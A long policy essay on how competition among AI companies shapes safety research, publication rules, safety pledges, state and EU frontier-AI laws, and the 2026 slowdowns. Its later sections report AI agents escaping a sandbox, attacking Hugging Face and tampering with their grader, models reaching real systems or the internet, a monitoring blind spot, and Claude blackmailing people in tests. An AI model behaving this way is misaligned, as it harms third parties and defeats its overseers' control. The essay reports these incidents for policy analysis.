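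The same records could show whether competition affects how carefully companies test their models. Companies know when they finished training each model, which tests they ran, which they dropped and when they released it. If they shortened testing whenever a competitor announced a launch, the dates would show it. Only the companies now hold these records, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. An outside evaluator with regular access to a company could collect the records without publishing the contents of any individual study.

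## What employees and company rules say about publishing

Outsiders cannot see which studies a company leaves unpublished, but they can get some idea of why it withholds them from its publication rules and the people who work under those rules. Google is a useful first example because reporters described its rules both before and after ChatGPT gave it a strong rival in language models.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

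In 2020 Google used language models in products such as Search and Gmail, which no rival chatbot threatened. It already checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets, and that June it added a "sensitive topics" review, according to a Reuters investigation in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", but did not list helping competitors as a reason for the review.

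In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to show its technology in a negative light. The draft of one paper raised concerns that systems which recommend videos and articles could spread disinformation and unfair results. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version said that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and it left out all of the draft's references to Google's products.

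Another of the papers showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. It was safety research by almost any definition, and getting it through review took more than 100 emails. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, complained to hundreds of colleagues that Google's lawyers had made the team change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that the lawyers had corrected legal terms and were not trying to control the tone. That could explain an objection to the word "breach", but it is a weak explanation for changing "dangers", which is an ordinary word.

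Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models because it didn't meet the company's standards. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, argued that the paper dwelt on harms and ignored efforts to reduce them. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google later changed its review process to make it more consistent and transparent, and its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) connected the change to a prominent researcher's departure. So pressure from staff had some effect on the rules even when Google had no strong commercial rival in language models.

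Google changed its rules again in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers could now publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, relaying a Washington Post report, attributes the decision partly to a worry that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

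In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google's main AI research team two years earlier, had further tightened its publishing rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting, which they said was meant to protect the company's edge. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

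Fear of helping competitors had clearly become a much stronger motive by then, and the restrictions changed accordingly. A company worried about embarrassment can publish a method and soften the wording, as Google did in 2020, but one worried about helping a rival has to withhold the method itself. Because the field moves so fast, withholding it for six months may be enough to get most of the benefit.

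Google still worried about embarrassment, though. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse. In 2020 Google had mainly worried about lawyers, regulators and the press, but by 2025 it also had to worry about how its Gemini models compared with OpenAI's. Such comparisons are supposed to make companies publish good results, but they can also lead companies to withhold unfavorable research.

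DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is odd if the company only wanted to look better than its rival. It may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models. Cigarette companies similarly came to prefer saying nothing about health over frightening each other's customers.

If only one company were left, it would have little use for a six-month embargo and couldn't look worse than a rival. It would probably keep something like the sensitive topics review, since Google introduced that when its position in language models was fairly secure. But this compares one company at two times, and the company had reorganised in between. Google's main research division wrote the 2020 rules, while the 2025 rules came from DeepMind, which had its own leaders and habits.

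It is also unclear how much safety research the 2025 rules affected. *On closed-door AI safety research*, the essay on safety hoarding, praises DeepMind for publishing a roughly 100-page paper on its approach to making AGI safe. That paper came out in the same month as the Financial Times report. A general plan like that gives a competitor little to copy, but a training method that made Gemini both safer and more useful could easily count as strategic.

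### Getting a safety paper approved

Carlini's experience covers both periods. He stayed at Google for four years after the dispute over his paper and left in March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he published only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules were. He believes that research on the security flaws of AI systems should be open by default and that scientists should write it without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He writes that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs. Because he keeps the details of his complaints private, his post is strong evidence of obstruction but weaker evidence of its motive. His remark about legal hedging suggests that the old fear of embarrassment still mattered.

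He moved to Anthropic, where he expected more freedom. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs products, but does publish safety research, because every company needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He admits that another recruit might not get the assurances Anthropic gave him. His move fits the argument that rivalry helps through competition for staff, since a researcher who wanted to publish left a stricter company for one that promised to let him.

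Carlini had two other choices, a university post and a new non-profit with several interested funders. He preferred a company that trains large models because he could influence the models' design before release. If only one such company existed, someone with his aims would have to accept its publication rules or give up that influence. A monopolist could therefore probably restrict publication a good deal before losing researchers like him.

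People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how free they were to publish. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that many people work on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He said that most of this work goes unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there", but he did not explain why it goes unpublished. He worked on Codex, a coding product, so he may have known more about the amount of safety work than about how safety papers were approved.

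Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in an online discussion that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He and French-Owen could both be right, because Gao thought the unpublished work was mostly on practical risks. Gao had never met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, but Steven Adler, a former colleague, had met it on several projects. Gao accepted that other people had probably been blocked and described himself as unusually willing to ignore incentives. His account shows that a determined researcher could publish at OpenAI, but it may not apply to an average one.

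Gao attributes unpublished safety work more to rewards than to secrecy. He said OpenAI gives people more credit for putting a safeguard into a product than for writing a paper about it. Competition may strengthen that preference, because a company hurrying to release products is less willing to let employees spend time on papers. French-Owen recalls feeling pressure to launch a coding agent, and his team built Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights. If the race slowed but OpenAI still promoted people for shipping products, many would spend the extra time on products.

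Two more former OpenAI employees spoke privately to the forum essay's author. One, a policy researcher, said that approval had become harder to get over several years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, so this account may be out of date. Because nobody else can question either person or check what they meant, their accounts are much weaker evidence than Carlini's signed post.

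Miles Brundage's account is a useful check on the harsher ones, because he helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. He led its team on AGI readiness and left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. That scrutiny came with OpenAI's prominence, and a company that won the race outright would be even more prominent. OpenAI disbanded his team when he left. Fortune (2024) also reported claims that staff had only nine days to test the safety of the GPT-4o model before its launch, which is evidence of rushed testing but is little evidence about publication.

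A dispute over OpenAI's economic research shows the same fear of bad publicity. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. His farewell message described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to sources quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The company had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two people left as a result. Job losses are not what most people mean by AI safety, but a rival could hardly use an estimate of them to build a better model, so fear of helping competitors cannot explain why OpenAI would withhold one.

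Anthropic's staff gave the most favourable accounts. In late 2023 a prominent employee told the forum essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. A lead researcher later said that people were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were senior and still worked there, so they had reasons to speak well of the company and may have had more freedom than junior colleagues. Their accounts are consistent with Anthropic's large number of safety papers.

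Openness can also bring a company bad press. One commenter on the essay complained that many news articles attacked Claude after Anthropic reported tests in which the model blackmailed people, although few competitors were publishing similar research. A monopolist that published such a result would get the same headlines, but it would not have to worry about readers switching to a competitor that had kept quiet.

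These accounts come from about a dozen people. Most of the critics had left, and most of the people who defended their company still worked there. Researchers who are content, or who signed agreements not to criticise their employer, seldom write farewell posts. The accounts are still better evidence of motives than a count of papers, especially where staff describe a motive that the company would rather not advertise. For example, DeepMind's scientists said that it was protecting its lead, while the company talked about its commitment to research.

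The companies prefer to give danger as the reason for withholding research. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. He may well have meant it, since he had worried about AGI for years. But a company that wanted to keep its methods from Google without looking selfish would give the same reason. If Sutskever was sincere, a monopolist would have just as much reason to withhold its research.

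### Did researchers leave in 2026 in order to publish?

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Of the people who left in the most recent year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

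Zeki's founder pointed out that DeepMind tightened its publication rules over the same period, and his researchers think the rules may have made it less appealing. But the five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the recent departures: cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the race, and shares in companies that had yet to go public. One former engineer complained more about the work people were given than about limits on publishing, saying that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

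Where the leavers went also suggests that publishing was a minor reason for leaving. More of them went to Meta and OpenAI combined than to Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff complain about its publication rules. A few people with strong views, such as Carlini, will change employers to publish safety research. Money and the choice of projects seem to matter more to most of the others, so competition for staff probably puts only modest pressure on a company to publish.

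### Promises that depend on rivals

Two companies' safety policies include clauses about their rivals, so readers can work out what obligations each company would have to the public if those rivals disappeared. Both clauses are mainly about how carefully the company develops AI.

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards after a rival releases a risky system, but OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Without a rival, nothing could trigger this exception, and the ordinary requirements would apply.

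In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional pledge to pause with a promise, quoted by Axios, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The new promise applies only if safety requires a delay and Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead".

The table shows what each policy would require if a model needed more safety work.

| Situation | May OpenAI lower its safeguards? | Must Anthropic delay? |
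|---|---|---|
| Several companies are close together | Yes, if a rival releases a risky system and OpenAI's other conditions hold | No |
| Anthropic is far ahead | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes |
| All companies slow down but stay close together | Yes, on the same conditions, though rivals may trigger them less often | No |
| The company in question is the only one left | No | Yes |

If Anthropic were the only company left, it would have the largest lead possible, and its policy would again require something close to the original pause. But if every company halved its speed and they all stayed level, none would have a significant lead, so the policy would not oblige Anthropic to wait for safety work, even though it would be under less pressure. The obligation depends on Anthropic's lead, not on how fast the companies are moving. A voluntary slowdown or a common rule would therefore need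 its own requirement to delay unsafe models.

If every company adopted Anthropic's wording, the promise would bind at most one of them at a time, and in a close race it would bind none. The company trying to catch up, which is often the one most tempted to cut corners, would be free to do so. The promise also depends heavily on what Anthropic believes. Even the last American company could decide that it had no significant lead because a Chinese laboratory or a secret government project might be close behind.

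It is harder to know whether rivalry caused the companies to weaken their promises or just gave them a respectable excuse. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might never have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so he also has a view to promote. But a company does have an interest in saying that competition forced it to weaken a promise, because otherwise it would have to admit that it found the promise burdensome.

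The companies' policies give a rival's behaviour as the reason for less caution, which makes the same exceptions harder to justify once the rival is gone. A sole survivor that wanted to keep those exceptions would have to rewrite its policy in public, and people could compare the new version with the old. It could still do so, since these policies are voluntary and Anthropic has already replaced a stricter pledge with its current one.

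## What the law requires of a company without rivals

A company that outlasted its competitors could drop its voluntary promises, but it would still have to obey the law. A 2025 California law, the European Union's AI Act, and newer laws in New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI systems to publish some safety information. These laws apply based on the size of the model a company trains, its revenue, or its decision to sell in Europe, whether or not it has competitors. A sole survivor would presumably meet all three criteria.

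### What the public sees and what officials see

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They can publish this summary in a system card.

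Other information goes only to the state. About every three months, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risks of models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Both reports are exempt from California's public records law.

European officials get much more information, though the public may get less. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers models that could cause very large-scale harm. When a company puts such a model on the market, it gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted report with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, all the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.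 The company publishes a summary, without sensitive commercial information, only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes a further exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A new state office will be able to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first of these state laws to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It also includes rules on publishing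 the audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

| Rules | What a large developer publishes | What it sends to officials | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risk tests with each new model | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | In force |
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model report; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | In force |
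| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Disclosures; incidents | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; summary of risk tests with each new model; information on audits | Risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Starts January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

(The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and its 72-hour limit from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The limit drops to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.)

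Some of these rules would work differently with only one company left. California lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. A company with no competitor to use its secrets would have a weaker case for removing them, though it could still cite cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From 2027 the state will also give legislators a yearly report on safety incidents that combines the figures and leaves out companies' names. If the law covered only one company, everyone would know whose incidents they were. Officials might then include less in the report, because they must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety.

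The most useful European rule for the public may be the Code's requirement that a company give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Bad results would still come out under this rule after the race ended, because the people who publish them don't work for the company. The rule doesn't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

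The other ways the race could end would change the duties more. If the money ran out, a developer's revenue could fall below $500 million, and most of California's requirements would stop applying to it the following year. If the government took over, SB 53 would apply to little of what followed, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

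### Models that nobody outside the company uses

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others. A company with competitors can seldom keep its best model to itself for long, because customers would go to a competitor with a better one. A company without rivals could use its best model internally for a year, perhaps to design the next one, without publishing a report on it under the California law. If it released one model a year instead of four, it would have to publish only a quarter as many reports. Competition therefore affects how much companies publish under SB 53, even though the law applies without it too.

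The company would still have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally, and its public framework would have to explain how it manages them. An earlier version of the bill would also have made risk assessments of models used internally public, but late amendments removed this requirement, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. That change matters much more for a company that doesn't need to release anything.

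In Europe, too, the full report is due when a company puts a model on the market. The Code also requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's development. For their most capable models on sale, they must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. So a sole company that kept selling an old model while improving a secret one would have little new to report about the old one. It would have to describe, in general terms, how it planned to develop the model over the next six months.

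### A duty to test is not a duty to do research

All these rules concern a company's own models. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then to follow that description. It doesn't require the developer to look for better methods or publish any it finds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized", and the law firms that describe the New York and Illinois laws mention no duty to do or publish research either.

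The European Code comes closest to requiring research. A signatory must run tests that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It must also model how harm might occur and estimate its likelihood and severity. This is safety research in the broad sense, because it measures harm that a model could do, but a company can meet the requirement with existing methods. The Code's introduction includes the aim of encouraging companies to advance the state of the art in safety, but the Code doesn't oblige them to do so or set anything like an annual quota of experiments or papers.

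The difference matters because the law mostly leads companies to publish more test scores, while the findings they most want to withhold are methods. If the last company discovered a way to detect deception in any AI system, it could describe the method to the AI Office as one of its safeguards and give the public one vague sentence about it. The secrecy would hurt university researchers and the developers of smaller models, even though the company would have no competitors to harm.

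The laws may also discourage companies from promising more than they have to. In California a company writes its own framework and can face a civil penalty for breaking it. It can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. During the race, an ambitious promise might attract a cautious customer or recruit and so be worth the legal risk. A company without rivals would gain less from such a promise while running the same legal risk.

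### Standards that depend on other companies

Legislators and regulators borrowed many of these requirements from practices that companies had already adopted in the race to the top. The California Legislature noted that the major developers had established safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some reported too little. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by Oxford researchers, compared a draft of the Code with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its measures.

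The Code's standard also depends on what other companies do. It defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most capable models as the best for assessing and reducing risk. If there were only one provider, best practice would be whatever that provider accepted. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and if there were only one company, its own view would be the consensus. But the company must also describe how it uses national and international standards, which outsiders can help to write.

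"State of the art" is a safer phrase, because universities, government institutes and testing organisations can also advance the state of the art. But they couldn't know whether their methods worked on the last company's models without access to those models.

A safety improvement also has different legal effects when a company has no rivals. Suppose one of five companies finds a better test for dangerous biological knowledge. If the others accept it as best practice, regulators can expect all five to run it, so the inventor's rivals bear the cost too. A sole company that found the test would raise the standard only for itself. It would have a reason to keep quiet about the test, or not to look for one, unless the test saved it money or prevented an accident it feared.

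Companies also learn from their rivals' accidents. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a company to reassess its framework or update its report. If only one developer remained, it would have to learn mainly from incidents involving its own models.

In a negligence case, a court usually has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and judges often consider what others in the same business do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic case showing that matching the industry may not be enough. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply receivers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry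 may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

So the last AI company could not escape liability just by showing that nobody else was more careful. But Hand could point to one tug line that had supplied its crews with receivers, and to suitable sets that anyone could buy cheaply. A judge who asked whether a sole AI company should have used some safeguard would need similar proof that the safeguard existed and worked. That proof might come from a university, or from the company's own files if its researchers had developed the safeguard and managers had left it unused. But a company worried about such a lawsuit might prefer that its researchers never create those files. The court would also hear the case only after somebody had been hurt.

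### Attempts to override the states

Congress could also change the American rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a light national standard in March 2026, and in July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could displace some state laws. By late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these executive efforts had produced a statute.

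Members of the House had been working on their own bills, including a June draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, one of the Act's two sponsors proposed to override only the weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These requirements could partly close the gap for models that a company uses only internally.

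State AI laws remain in force for now. At a conference panel in December, a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about how much state law Congress should override. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the legislator and the advocate did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that the lobbyist doubted any law would be comprehensive.

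### One company and its regulator

A company without rivals might have more influence over its regulators, because it would receive the whole benefit of its lobbying and employ most of the experts on its own technology. If it called a proposed test impossible, no competitor could tell officials that the test was cheap and practical. Competing companies sometimes disagree in public about regulation. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

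The history of these laws supports the idea only indirectly, because legislators wrote all of them while several companies were competing. It does show that an industry of competing companies can get rules softened. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law requires none. Late changes also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state weakened its requirements after pressure from the technology industry. Companies that compete for customers can still want the same thing from a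 legislature, so a company that lost its rivals might gain less influence than one would expect.

Industry pressure also fails quite often. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. In Utah, an AI safety bill died after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), so the federal government may have been the decisive opponent there. Voters matter too. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A single very powerful AI company would be an obvious target for politicians, as Bell was.

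Enforcement may be a bigger problem than lobbying. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that SB 53 counts as large. While companies compete, publicity about a violation could cost the offender far more than the penalty, because its customers could leave for a rival. A company without rivals would face the same penalty but lose fewer customers.

Auditors in Illinois would also have more reason to avoid offending the company they audit. The Utah legislator at the December panel worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the New York garages show how such a conflict can affect a test. With five AI companies to audit, an auditor that offended one could still work for the others, but with only one company, it would lose the whole market. A state could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company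 for the work.

Regulators would then still need to know what a good test looks like. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, so officials could hear from those employees as well as from the company's lawyers. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It would help a regulator but wouldn't by itself make anything public.

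## The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work for safety reasons, and their chief executives asked the whole industry to slow down. The companies were still rivals, so nobody has yet seen what they would do if the race ended. But the pauses give some idea of what happens to safety work when a company hurries a little less.

The first of these pauses followed an accident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when about 1,200 of them got out of their sandbox, a sealed environment for running software that might do damage. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. In the same month, employees of the leading companies published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government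 to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

On 18 August OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days earlier Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it too had stopped some training after Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. That pause lasted several weeks, so a company can evidently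 take more care for weeks before it tells the public.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually reach a global agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him within nine hours. Later that month, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The voluntary White House accord also came in September, but in Gan's model the controls and audits it promised would not slow the race.

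OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If the safety and security work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

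### What stopped and what continued

| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; some tests of Astra | Smaller training runs to study how models behave |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments; outsiders' hacking tests of unreleased models | A search of past tests for escapes |
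| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Trials in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's own defences |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and safety work |

In the first three pauses, some safety testing stopped along with development. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* confirms that OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. The companies had good reason to stop the tests, which had caused the accidents. To find out how well a model can hack, testers remove its safeguards and run it thousands of times on problems that reward persistence. A company that fears another escape has to stop these tests until it has a stronger sandbox.

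OpenAI tried to limit the damage to research by moving its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, but a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August. A slowdown that follows a security failure can therefore reduce safety research for a few weeks. Anthropic's November delay shouldn't have that effect, since it only postpones a model that nobody has begun to train.

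Anthropic's best-known transfer of staff happened before any of these pauses. In early April, its security team decided that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the transfer as part of the response to the summer's incidents, and this error makes the pauses look more productive than they were.

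The April transfer still shows a company giving up new features in the middle of the race. But it is weak evidence about safety research, because security engineers protect a company's most expensive property from theft, and a company would pay for that even if it cared about nothing else.

The autumn transfers are better evidence that slower development frees people for safety work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* instead reports that more than 100 people had already moved. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and without knowing the size of the teams, it is hard to tell how much capability work those teams gave up.

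Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing safety staff. According to Axios, those who left recently include Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety-related teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, competition for staff partly caused the pause, since people who quit over safety can usually find a job at a rival.

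### What the companies published

The companies disclosed a good deal during these months, and one disclosure led directly to another. Anthropic says it searched its past tests because OpenAI had revealed what its own agents did in July. Anthropic found three cases and reported them on 30 July. Similarly, other banks reported their bad loans after Citibank did. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to build simulated versions of the Hugging Face attack for testing its own models. A sole AI company would have had no disclosures from a competitor to prompt a search or help it build tests.

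Outside evaluators got more access than before. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a review of OpenAI's internal safeguards. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes. The review was a pilot from earlier in the year, so the autumn's pause did not cause it.

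METR also studied how fast Anthropic was developing its models, using interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions but removed a lot from the published report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was because the causes of the faster progress were commercially sensitive and publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for speeding up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR said the missing parts included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

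Companies seldom say so openly that disclosure would help their competitors. McCandlish's commercial reason would be much weaker if Anthropic had no rivals. The worry about a roadmap would remain as long as anyone else had the computers to follow it, and it is also a fair safety concern. Rivalry reduced what the public learned in this case, although Anthropic had invited the evaluators in while it was still racing.

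### Does safety research need new models?

One objection to pausing is that researchers learn about dangerous behaviour by studying the latest models, so a company that stops making new ones will soon run out of things to learn. OpenAI's experience before the July attack supports this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things that nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. Work on older models might not have revealed those failures.

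But OpenAI then paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. The problem arose in the new model, and the researchers worked on it without needing an even newer one.

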